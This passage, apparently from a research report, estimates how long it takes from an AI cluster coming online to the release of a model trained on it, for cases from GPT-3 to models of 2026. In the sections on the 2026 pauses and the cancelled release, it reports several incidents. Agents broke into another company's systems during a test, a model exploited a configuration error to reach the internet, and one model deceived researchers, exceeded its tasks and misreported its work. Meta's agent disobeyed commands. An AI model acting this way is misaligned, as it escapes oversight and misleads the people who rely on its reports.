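The launch of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 supports part of this, because a shortage of chips delayed the release to most customers, though only by days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a giant, expensive model and said the company had run out of GPUs, so the model would go first to subscribers on the $200-a-month plan. Subscribers on the cheaper plan got it about a week later, once OpenAI had added chips.

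GPT-5.5 is a better test, because OpenAI released it close to the date on which Nesov's estimate would allow a larger flagship. It does not appear to have been a finished model waiting for racks. Nesov dates the first real cloud access to GB200 racks to around spring 2025, so the 12 to 18 months would end between spring and autumn of 2026. GPT-5.5 arrived at the start of that window, within weeks of the reported end of pretraining. OpenAI offered it to paying subscribers on the first day and said that it responded as fast as GPT-5.4. Axios reported that OpenAI held back API access to add cybersecurity safeguards, and the company published its account of the API safeguards the next day.

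It does not refute Nesov either. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, only about 200 MW was running at Abilene, so that site had not yet supplied the extra capacity he expected. OpenAI may have had enough new racks elsewhere, or it may have made GPT-5.5 small enough to run well on older ones. The speed claim fits both explanations, and outsiders cannot tell which is right without knowing the model's size. By September OpenAI was confident enough to promise Astra to all its paying subscribers within days, although it had built the model with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). September was 16 or 17 months after the first cloud access, within Nesov's window.

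I think the argument better explains which model a company decides to train than how long the company takes to release a finished model.

A developer knows well in advance which chips it will have for serving, so it can choose a model size that suits them instead of finishing a model and delaying its release. A shortage of racks would then make the next model a smaller improvement, and the lag could stay the same.

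### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each type of work separately before letting that work resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

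Astra was not involved in the break-in, but the pause covered some of its training. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached "Critical", the level in its safety rules for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. That conclusion brought further requirements, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI later confirmed that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. Astra may therefore have been delayed for longer than the two weeks of the formal pause.

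Part of the delay affected later models, because OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run, which was for future versions of Astra, until 28 August. The new monitoring will also slow every later run a little. Software now checks all the text a model produces during RL that involves tool use, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful systems. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes of an alert. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what is used to generate the text. If four or five GPUs generate attempts for every one that updates the model, as with Beam, monitoring would add between four and five days to a four-week campaign on the same chips.

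A second pause began around 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed RL training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

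The September training pause did not stop OpenAI from releasing models it had already trained. It launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the week after the pause began, according to the dates in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). A pause delays models still in training, so its effect on releases may only appear weeks or months later.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

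OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but decided against it in late September. Gangwar, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it had been given. OpenAI gave reporters a milder explanation, saying that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

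Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, the one most likely to behave as intended. In a test built from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted systems outside its task in about half the attempts, while Astra never did. An update to a well-behaved model can evidently behave worse than the original, so a forecaster cannot assume the next version will pass the same tests as quickly.

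On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in place of a model it had planned to launch in October and then cancelled, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers therefore got an improved Astra between two and a half and seven weeks later than planned, depending on the intended October date. The cancelled model has no release date, so anyone measuring lags from releases would miss it, even though OpenAI had the capability in house and had finished enough of the model to test it.

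### The cost of waiting

Delaying a release is expensive for a company selling frontier models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in June 2026 that developers earn back a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). Each week of delay shortens this period. If it would have lasted four months with even sales, a one-week delay costs the company about 6% of the period's income, and a six-week delay about 35%.

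These figures apply when one company delays its release and its competitors do not. If a safety problem or a new rule delays everyone, each company loses much less, because its profitable period starts later but is no shorter. A company that pauses alone bears the full cost, so it has a reason to keep its pauses short.

Companies have also been releasing models more often. GPT-5.5 came out a week after Anthropic's latest model. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026 and Sol and Luna later that month, and had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. When releases are this close together, a company loses less by dropping one version and putting its improvements into the next than it would if a new flagship came out once a year. OpenAI did this.

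Competition may also have ended one of the longest delays of the year, that of Meta's Muse, an agent that operates apps on a user's behalf. The model that powers it, Muse Spark, had been out since April, though ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls Muse itself an AI model. A Meta vice president told reporters for The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* that by April the company had a version of the agent it could have released. Meta spent the following months on safety, after the agent had disobeyed commands and led employees to buy from fraudulent websites. In August a rival agent from Instinct, a 14-person startup, became popular. Three people with knowledge of a meeting that month said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declared Muse ready despite the risks, and the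 company released it on 8 September. Meta denies that Instinct was the reason and points to the months it had already waited.

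## How long was the lag for clusters opened from 2020 to 2024?

xAI released Grok 3 about five and a half months after its Colossus 1 cluster reached 100,000 chips. This is the only case from 2020 to 2024 with good public dates at both ends. GPT-4 probably took 10 to 14 months from the time its cluster was ready. For the other models, the companies did not say when the cluster started running or how much of it they used, so most of the lags below are rough estimates or minimums.

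| Cluster | First racks running | Capacity the model used | General release | Lag | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2020 machine for OpenAI (10,000 V100s) | Between late 2019 and May 2020 | Part of the machine | GPT-3, November 2021 (limited access from June 2020) | 18 to 24 months* (1 to 6 to limited access) | Weak: no start date |
| Microsoft's Iowa cluster (20,000 to 25,000 A100s) | By early 2022 | Probably most of it, from about May 2022 | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 10 to 14 months | Fair: start inferred, end firm |
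| Meta's two clusters of 24,576 H100s | Probably by January 2024 | Up to 16,384 H100s | Llama 3, 18 April 2024; Llama 3.1, 23 July 2024 | At least 3 months; at least 6 months | Fair: minimums only |
| xAI's Colossus 1 | 11 August 2024 (25,000 H100s) | About 100,000 H100s, by 2 September 2024 | Grok 3, 17 February 2025 | 5.5 months | Firm |
| Colossus 1 after doubling | As above | About 200,000 GPUs, by 17 February 2025 | Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | 4.7 months (10.2 from the first 100,000) | Release firm, start less so |
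| Microsoft's Goodyear site, Arizona | Before January 2025 | Unknown, probably one of several sites | GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | Perhaps 9 months or more* | Weak: link to the model unconfirmed |
| Meta's cluster of more than 100,000 H100s | By 30 October 2024 | A small share | Llama 4, 5 April 2025 | At least 5 months* | Weak: the model did not need the cluster |

An asterisk marks a lag with no usable date for when the cluster had enough capacity for the run.

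### Microsoft's 2020 machine and GPT-3

Microsoft announced its first supercomputer for OpenAI on 19 May 2020, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft just built ‘one of the top five most powerful’ supercomputers* (2020). Microsoft had built the 10,000-GPU machine exclusively for OpenAI. The announcement did not mention GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced nine days later in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The paper says OpenAI trained the models on Nvidia V100 GPUs on "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft". The chips match those on a slide by Russinovich in *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation*, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, has since confirmed that this machine trained GPT-3.

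Microsoft has not published the date the machine started running. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said in 2024 that the company built it in 2019, while Scott said 2020. Microsoft designed and deployed it in six months, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Says It’s Built a Top-Five Supercomputer in the Cloud for AI*. If that work began after Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, the machine was complete in January 2020 at the earliest, although some racks could have been running before then.

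GPT-3 needed only part of the machine. OpenAI trained the model, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the method Reflection used for Beam, the run took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A V100 peaks at about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilization, 10,000 V100s would have finished in about a week and 2,500 in about a month. Training could therefore have fitted easily into the first months of 2020, or started on the first racks before the machine was complete.

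OpenAI opened an API for GPT-3 in June 2020 (Microsoft, 2020), giving the first outside users access one to six months after the cluster started running. But developers had to join a waitlist until November 2021. Under this report's definition, the general release came when the waitlist ended, which makes the lag 18 to 24 months. The lag was long because OpenAI was cautious in opening its first commercial product, and it is a poor guide to later models, which companies have sold from the first day.

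### The Iowa cluster and GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) dates the end of training to August 2022, and the company released the model to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 14 March 2023. The start of the lag is harder to date, because OpenAI withheld all details of the hardware, citing competition and safety.

SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI used about 20,000 A100s, the generation between the V100 and the H100, for 90 to 100 days. Counting back from August puts the start of the run in about May 2022. The estimate also fits the formula for run time. The chips had a combined peak of 6.28 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so they would have completed 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days at about 42% utilization. With Epoch AI's figure of 25,000 chips, the run would have taken about 76 days at the same utilization.

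The cluster was running before May. OpenAI wrote in March 2023 that it had trained GPT-3.5 "a year ago" as a "first 'test run' of the system", and had found and fixed some bugs. Scott said in 2024 that Microsoft delivered the machine in 2022. Based on these statements, the first large job ran in early 2022 and the GPT-4 run followed a few months later. The lag is about 10 months if the cluster first had enough chips for GPT-4 in May, and up to 14 months if it had them in January.

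Before GPT-4, this cluster produced a model in the GPT-3.5 series that ran ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Measured to the cluster's first widely used model, the lag was nine to eleven months.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Project Osmium* suggests a much earlier start. It describes a site in Cumming, Iowa, where one building reportedly held about 25,000 A100s that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.5. Its timeline lists the site's first building as operational on 1 January 2021, which would make the lag 26 months. That date probably refers to the building rather than the chips, since a company can fill a building with ordinary servers and install AI chips later, or install them over many months. Similarly, Microsoft's *How a small city in Iowa became an epicenter for advancing AI* describes the physical infrastructure for a supercomputer in Iowa as already in place in 2019, before Microsoft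 and OpenAI had designed one. Scott's 2022 date and OpenAI's account of a test run are consistent with each other, so the table uses them.

An outsider in the summer of 2022 would have had very little evidence that a large training run was in progress. Microsoft's Iowa data centers used about 11.5 million gallons of water that July, roughly 6% of the local water district's total, according to NewsNation's *Artificial intelligence technology behind ChatGPT was built in Iowa*. That is consistent with a large run, but the figure also depends on the weather, because Microsoft draws water there only when the temperature passes 29.3°C, and it includes the company's other data centers in the area.

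### Meta's 24,576-chip clusters and Llama 3

Meta publicly described its two clusters on 12 March 2024, but Mark Zuckerberg had said on 18 January that the company was already training Llama 3. Meta released two Llama 3 models on 18 April, and the training data for the larger one, with 70 billion parameters, included text from as late as December 2023. If Zuckerberg was referring to training on the new clusters, the lag was at least three months.

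Pretraining accounts for little of this interval. Meta reported 6.4 million GPU-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model, which 16,384 H100s could deliver in 16 days. The 405-billion-parameter model took about 30.8 million GPU-hours, or 78 days on the same number of chips. Meta was still training it when the smaller models came out, and released it as Llama 3.1 on 23 July, at least six months after the clusters were probably running.

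The two releases came from the same clusters, three months apart, but only the later one used a large part of their capacity for a long time. The April release came first because it was small, so it would have misled a forecaster trying to predict when the clusters would produce their biggest model.

### Colossus 1 and Grok 3

xAI built Colossus 1 in a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Its owner, Elon Musk, announced progress at nearly every step, so the timeline has fewer gaps than any other from this period. The chip counts in it come from Epoch AI.

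| Date | Event | Time before Grok 3's release |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2024 | Musk announces that training has started, on what he calls a cluster of 100,000 H100s | 6.9 months |
| 11 August 2024 | About 25,000 H100s are running | 6.2 months |
| 2 September 2024 | About 100,000 H100s are running; Musk announces that xAI has brought the cluster online | 5.5 months |
| Early January 2025 | Musk says that pretraining is complete | About 1.5 months |
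| 17 February 2025 | xAI releases Grok 3 to paying subscribers; about 200,000 GPUs are running | 0 |

The headline lag depends on the size of Grok 3's training run. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s deliver about that much in a month, so the cluster could have supplied at most about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP between early September and early January. A run near that maximum would have needed all 100,000 chips, which makes the lag 5.5 months. A run just over 10²⁶ FLOP would have needed only about 25,000 chips for those four months, so the lag would be measured from 11 August and come to 6.2 months.

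The larger run is more likely, because Musk said that Grok 3 had ten times the training compute of Grok 2 and xAI had little reason to leave most of its new chips idle. The table therefore uses 5.5 months.

It is unclear whether all 100,000 chips had enough power in September. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs the regional grid, approved 150 MW for the site only on 7 November 2024. Until then, xAI relied on a small grid connection and gas turbines brought to the site. If the turbines could not carry the full load, the cluster reached 100,000 working chips later than Musk claimed, perhaps as late as November, which would shorten the lag to 3.4 months. The longest estimate, counted from Musk's July announcement, is 6.9 months. The true lag almost certainly lies between these two estimates, a narrower range than for any other case here.

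The split between the stages also differs from GPT-4's. Both companies spent three to four months on pretraining, although xAI had about 15 times as much 16-bit computing power as OpenAI. OpenAI then spent about seven months on tuning and testing, while xAI spent about six weeks. Nearly all of the difference in lag between the two models comes from the time before pretraining, when OpenAI was using the cluster for GPT-3.5, and the time after it. In both cases, the cluster's date predicts the end of pretraining fairly well, but the release date depends on how long the company then takes to release the model.

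Grok 3's release was also somewhat provisional. xAI called the February version a beta, and developers could not use it through an API until April, nearly two months later. The February release still counts as general because subscribers could already pay to use the model.

### Grok 4, a second model from the same site

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, less than five months after Grok 3. It appears to share Grok 3's base model, or one very close to it. xAI said it had used ten times as much compute for RL as it had for Grok 3's reasoning version, and that it had run this training on all 200,000 GPUs at Colossus.

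Grok 4's lag was 10.2 months counted from Colossus's first 100,000 chips, or 4.7 months counted from the doubling of the cluster to 200,000. Epoch AI creates a new entry in its cluster database when an upgrade substantially changes a cluster. By that approach, the doubled Colossus is a separate cluster and Grok 4 is its first model. The 4.7 months is best read as a minimum, because the date for the 200,000 chips is the day of the Grok 3 launch. That date probably comes from what xAI said at the event, and some of the new chips may have been running for weeks by then.

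A lack of compute did not delay Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which 200,000 H100s could supply in two and a half months at 40% utilization, and xAI had already done much of that work when it trained Grok 3. The rest of the interval presumably went into experiments, preparing tasks and checkers for RL, and testing. Colossus 1 produced two flagship models within a year, but nobody could have predicted from its construction when the second would arrive.

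### Microsoft's Arizona site and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Analysts have linked it to Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, where they counted about 100,000 H100s in three buildings in late 2024. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has confirmed the link. At the launch, OpenAI's researchers said they had pretrained the model across several data centers at once, so Goodyear was at most one of them.

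The public dates do not help much. The earliest entry for Goodyear in Epoch AI's data is for 16 January 2025 and lists 58,000 H100-equivalents. That date is only six weeks before the release, which is too short a time to pretrain, tune and test a model of this size. The entry seems to describe the site on a day when a good image was available, and the chips were probably there earlier.

A better clue comes from OpenAI, which announced on 28 May 2024 that it had "recently begun" training its next frontier model. Press reports that autumn said it had finished a training run for a large model in September. If both refer to GPT-4.5, the lag was at least nine months, including about five between the end of pretraining and the release. But both links to GPT-4.5 are guesses, and the May announcement shows when the run began, not when the cluster came online. The row could be wrong by several months,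 and Goodyear may not belong in it.

### Meta's 100,000-chip cluster and Llama 4

On 30 October 2024, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was training its Llama 4 models on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s. Meta released two of the smaller models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. The cluster was already in use when he spoke, so the lag was at least 5.2 months.

The lag in the Llama 4 row reflects Meta's release schedule, and its similarity to Grok 3's 5.5 months is a coincidence. The two lags therefore don't show that a 100,000-chip cluster takes about half a year to yield a model. Scout and Maverick hardly used the cluster. Meta reported about 7.4 million GPU-hours of pretraining for the two together, which 100,000 H100s could deliver in about three days, and it could have trained both on the clusters it had used for Llama 3. The much larger Llama 4 Behemoth did need the new cluster,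 but Meta did not release it alongside them.

### Clusters announced when the model was ready

Several of these clusters became public so late that measuring from their public dates gives almost no lag. Microsoft announced its 2020 machine nine days before OpenAI published GPT-3. The gap was even shorter for the Iowa cluster. *The insanely powerful supercomputer Microsoft built for AI workloads* (Bass, 2023) described Microsoft's work for OpenAI on 13 March 2023, a day before GPT-4 came out, and Microsoft gave details of the infrastructure as OpenAI released the model, according to Data Center Dynamics. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disclosed the cluster's location only in late May, two months after GPT-4's release and well over a year after the cluster began running.

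Meta disclosed its pair of clusters five weeks before it released Llama 3. In each case the company had a reason to wait to disclose the cluster, because a cluster is more impressive next to a successful model and secrecy keeps competitors from estimating the size of the next model.

Lags measured from a cluster's first public report, the date that Pilz and colleagues mostly use, can be too short. The first report of the GPT-4 cluster came a year or more late, a far longer delay than they expect. A dataset built from announcements would therefore record a lag of about zero for GPT-4, when the true lag was at least ten months. xAI, by contrast, announced Colossus 1 as it came online in 2024, which is the main reason that Grok 3's lag is the best known.

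### The range for this period

The table also leaves out clusters that nobody has tied to a model. Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, was the largest data center in Epoch AI's series in August 2024, just before Colossus 1 passed it. It is not in the table because Google does not disclose which of its sites trains which model. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20% of existing AI supercomputers. The table overrepresents famous models and omits clusters that produced nothing notable, which probably makes the lag look more regular than it was.

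For models that used a large part of their cluster, the lag ran from about 5 to 14 months. Grok 3's lag of 5.5 months is the only firm estimate, and even that could have been under four months because of uncertainty about power. The estimates of 10 to 14 months for GPT-4 and at least six months for Llama 3.1 are reasonably solid, since the release dates are certain and the starting dates come from company statements. Grok 4's release date is also firm, but its lag depends on whether the doubled site counts as a new cluster. The evidence for GPT-3, GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 is too weak to narrow the range.

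## How long has the lag been for clusters opened in 2025 and 2026?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 just under seven months after the first building at Abilene was fully running. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 about three months after the cluster it probably used reached full size, though some of that cluster's chips may have started earlier. These are the only models publicly linked to one of the new giant sites, and the link for Grok is an inference. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google also run very large sites, but no public source links a released model to any of those sites.

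The table continues the one for 2020 to 2024. Capacities are in H100-equivalents, and an asterisk again marks a lag with no usable date for when the cluster had enough capacity for the run.

| Cluster | Running by | Capacity the model used | General release | Lag | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene (Oracle's GB200s for OpenAI) | 26 September 2025 (127,000) | Unknown, at most about 255,000 | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | 6.9 months* | Site firm, training stage in dispute |
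| Colossus 2, first cluster (110,000 GB200s) | 19 October 2025 (278,000) | Unknown | No model with a public link | None | None |
| Colossus 2, second cluster (110,000 GB300s) | 6 April 2026 (another 278,000) | Tens of thousands of GB300s | Grok 4.5, 8 July 2026 | 3.1 months | Release firm, site inferred |
| The same cluster | As above | Unknown | Grok 4.6, 12 August 2026 | 4.2 months* | Weak: site inferred, not a new base model |
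| Amazon's New Carlisle site, Indiana | 23 June 2025 (300,000) | Unknown | No model with a public link | None | User known (Anthropic) |
| Meta's Prometheus, Ohio | 14 October 2025 (87,000) | Unknown | No model with a public link | None | User known (Meta) |
| Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta | 14 October 2025 (388,000) | Unknown | No model with a public link | None | User likely (OpenAI, Microsoft) |
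| Google's sites | Various | Unknown | No model with a public link | None | User known (Google) |

### Five sites on the way to a gigawatt

The five largest sites opened or grew within about a year and a half. The first four columns of figures below are in thousands of H100-equivalents. Those for the final date come from Epoch AI's overall ranking, and the others come from its latest page for each site.

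| Site | End of October 2025 | End of December 2025 | End of June 2026 | Late November 2026 | IT power, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 278 | 278 | 1,112 | 1,475 | 1,246 MW |
| Abilene | 127 | 255 | 509 | 1,019 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | 300 | 471 | 686 | 818 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | 87 | 87 | 419 | 770 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 388 | 388 | 769 | 769 | 636 MW |

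Fairwater Atlanta doubled in size between October 2025 and November 2026 but went from the largest of the five to the smallest. New Carlisle draws more power than Abilene but has less computing capacity, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's newest ones. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis expected it to be the fourth.

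These steps in capacity matter for the lag because a model can only have used chips that were running before its release. None of the models in the first table can have used a gigawatt of computing power at one site.

### Abilene and GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published six days after GPT-5.5's release, says the company trained the model at its "flagship Stargate site in Abilene, Texas", which runs Nvidia GB200 systems. No other developer has named a training site so directly for a model from this period.

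The start of the lag is less clear. Oracle began delivering GB200 racks in June 2025, but nobody has published the date the first of them started working. The earliest date with good evidence of running chips is 26 September, when a satellite image showed cars neatly parked beside building 1 while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded building 2. Epoch AI judged that three months was long enough to fill building 1 with about 50,000 GB200s.

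The lag is 6.9 months counted from when building 1 came online. It is 10 months from the first deliveries in June, and 4 months from 24 December, when building 2 took the site to about 255,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's formal margin of error for a site like this is six months either way, but the deliveries and the developer's September announcement narrow that range. Building 1 is very unlikely to have started running before June or long after the end of September, so the lag from its first useful capacity is almost certainly between 6.5 and 10 months.

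Only the first two buildings were running when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so the model used at most a quarter of the finished site's capacity. If those two buildings had been used only to train GPT-5.5 from the day they opened, at 40% utilization and with 16-bit numbers, they would have delivered about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of March. That is more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, so the site had enough capacity for a very large run.

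Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave an earlier date for building 2, describing buildings 1 and 2 as both likely to be fully operational on 26 September. Under that estimate, which Epoch AI has since dropped, GPT-5.5 came out 6.9 months after the site reached 255,000 H100-equivalents, instead of 4 months.

### Which stage of training took place there?

OpenAI did not specify whether it pretrained GPT-5.5 at Abilene or only did reinforcement learning there. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* describes GPT-5.5's base model as OpenAI's first new one in almost 14 months. If OpenAI pretrained it at Abilene, the lag measures how long new chips took to produce a new base model. If not, it measures only how long they took to improve a model pretrained elsewhere.

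Several things suggest that the training at Abilene included pretraining. OpenAI's statement is unqualified, and "trained" usually includes pretraining. The site also had enough capacity. On 11 March, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was training a model at Abilene that he hoped would be the best in the world. On 24 March, press reports said that the company had recently finished pretraining its next model, codenamed Spud, which OpenAI's president later confirmed was GPT-5.5. If both accounts are accurate, the simplest explanation is that Altman was describing the end of Spud's pretraining.

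The timing is easier to explain if pretraining had already finished when Altman spoke on 11 March and he was describing RL alone. GPT-5.5 came out only six weeks later, and Nvidia staff had tested it for several weeks before that. If pretraining had still been running when he spoke, it would have left very little time for RL, which took four weeks even for the far smaller Beam. Two days after the release, SemiAnalysis also claimed that the work at Abilene was RL specifically.

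OpenAI also had other places to pretrain. Epoch AI estimates that by September 2025, Microsoft's Goodyear site in Arizona had about 210,000 H100-equivalents and the Osmium site in Iowa had about 150,000. OpenAI uses both. Goodyear alone could have delivered about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in ten weeks.

GB200 racks are especially useful for RL on a large model, because generating attempts is much like serving the model to users. A company with many H100s and a limited number of GB200s would have good reason to pretrain on the H100s and save the GB200s for RL.

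OpenAI's post is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company wrote it to argue for building more data centers and had little reason to mention any training done elsewhere. OpenAI almost certainly ran RL at Abilene. It may have pretrained the model there too, but the evidence leans slightly against that, mainly because the release came so soon after March. It might also have split pretraining between Abilene and other sites, just as it pretrained GPT-4.5 across several data centers.

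GPT-5.5 may not have been the first model trained at Abilene. OpenAI released several updates to GPT-5 while building 1 was running, and it could have done their RL there without announcing it. If so, the lag to the first improved model was shorter than 6.9 months, but nobody outside the company can measure it.

### Colossus 2, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

SpaceXAI's second site in Memphis grew faster than Abilene. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the start of land clearing to 28 February 2025 and the first working cluster to 19 October. The capacity figures are better than usual because SpaceX had to describe the site in its IPO filing. It listed a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s, a second of 110,000 GB300s, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s. Epoch AI matched these clusters to dates using satellite images of the cooling equipment, power calculations and Elon Musk's posts.

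SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It was available to anyone through the company's API and to users of the code editor Cursor on every plan, so this counts as general release even though SpaceXAI's consumer apps did not have it yet. The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026) gives dates of 8 and 9 June, but these must be errors, because the article refers to SpaceX's mid-June purchase of Cursor as a past event.

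SpaceXAI probably trained the model on the second cluster at Colossus 2. The only evidence about the hardware is the same article's report that the company used tens of thousands of GB300s, and its known GB300s were at Colossus 2. Colossus 1, the other candidate, had about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s in September 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*. The training section of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) does not include the site or the number of chips.

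Tens of thousands of GB300s is less than the cluster's full 110,000, so SpaceXAI did not need to wait for all of the chips. Fifty thousand, for example, would be about 126,000 H100-equivalents, a little under half of the cluster and almost the same as building 1 at Abilene. The lag is 3.1 months counting from 6 April, when Epoch AI believes the cluster was complete, but the run may have started earlier. The first set of new cooling units looked almost finished in an image from 13 January, and if enough GB300s were running by then, the lag was 5.8 months.

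The data cutoff is consistent with an early start. SpaceXAI gives January 2026 as the cutoff for pretraining data, and developers usually settle most of the data shortly before a run begins. In April the company reportedly had seven models in training at Colossus 2, and in May it reportedly finished a base model with 1.5 trillion parameters. If that model became Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI had about two months left for midtraining, RL and testing, slightly longer than the same steps took for Grok 3. A run on 50,000 GB300s from 6 April to the end of May would have delivered about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half of the estimate for all of Grok 4's training. A new and larger base model probably needed more, which is another reason to suspect that some of the chips were in use before April.

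SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, five weeks after Grok 4.5, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, classes Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuning of Grok 4.5, so it does not have a new base. The extra training included anonymized records of how people work in Cursor. Epoch AI reports that SpaceXAI doubled Colossus 2 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents in June, but Grok 4.6 may not be a product of that expansion, because the company could have trained it on a small part of the computing capacity it already had.

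No public source names a model that SpaceXAI trained on the first cluster at Colossus 2, whose 110,000 GB200s had been running for almost nine months when Grok 4.5 came out. The company may have used them for experiments, for serving, for the other models in training, or for Grok 5. Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* reported that Grok 5 was still unreleased in June 2026 after several delays. If the GB200s helped train Grok 4.5, the lag from the opening of the site was 8.6 months.

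### New Carlisle and Anthropic's models

Amazon built the New Carlisle site in Indiana for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that seven buildings were running by 23 June 2025. The estimate is based on the roofs, which had been complete for more than five months by then. The head of Amazon's cloud business gave firmer evidence in October, when he said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were already running in Indiana.

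Neither company has tied a particular Claude model to the site. On 29 October 2025, Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips in a project spread across three states. "Running" could mean training, serving or both. Indiana had only about half of the million chips, so the rest were elsewhere.

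Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, shows why the lag can't be calculated. If Anthropic trained it at New Carlisle, the lag was 11.5 months if the model needed only the first seven buildings, 5.5 months if it needed the capacity the site reached in December 2025, and 2.6 months if it needed the buildings that Epoch AI dates to March 2026. Anthropic might also have trained it at Amazon's Madison site in Mississippi, which had about 210,000 H100-equivalents by June 2025, or across several sites. All of these lags are plausible, and no public evidence favors any of them.

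### Prometheus and the Muse models

Meta owns and uses Prometheus. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* puts the site at 87,000 H100-equivalents on 14 October 2025 and 419,000 on 18 January 2026. If Meta trained Muse Spark there, the model's release in April 2026 came about six months after the first date and three months after the second. No public source confirms that it did, and Meta had other capacity, including a site in Temple, Texas, with about 170,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025.

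"Prometheus" is also a loose name for a cluster. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* describes how Meta joins its own halls, weatherproof tents and space in other companies' buildings into one training cluster over a dedicated network. Adding capacity therefore depends on the network and power as well as finished buildings, which are the easiest of the three to see in satellite images.

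Epoch AI's timeline for Prometheus changed a great deal in 2026. An earlier series put the site at about 760,000 H100-equivalents on 28 May, which made it the largest data center in the world. The October revision gives 419,000 for the same day, and on the new figures Prometheus never held the record. The best new evidence was an infrared drone video from 31 August, which showed heat from the roof vents of four of the six tents beside one gas power plant. The plant was running at about 69% of its capacity. Epoch AI counted only those four tents as operational. The tents had looked structurally complete in May, so treating finished buildings as working clusters would have dated the start of the lag at least three months too early.

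### Fairwater and GPT-6 Astra

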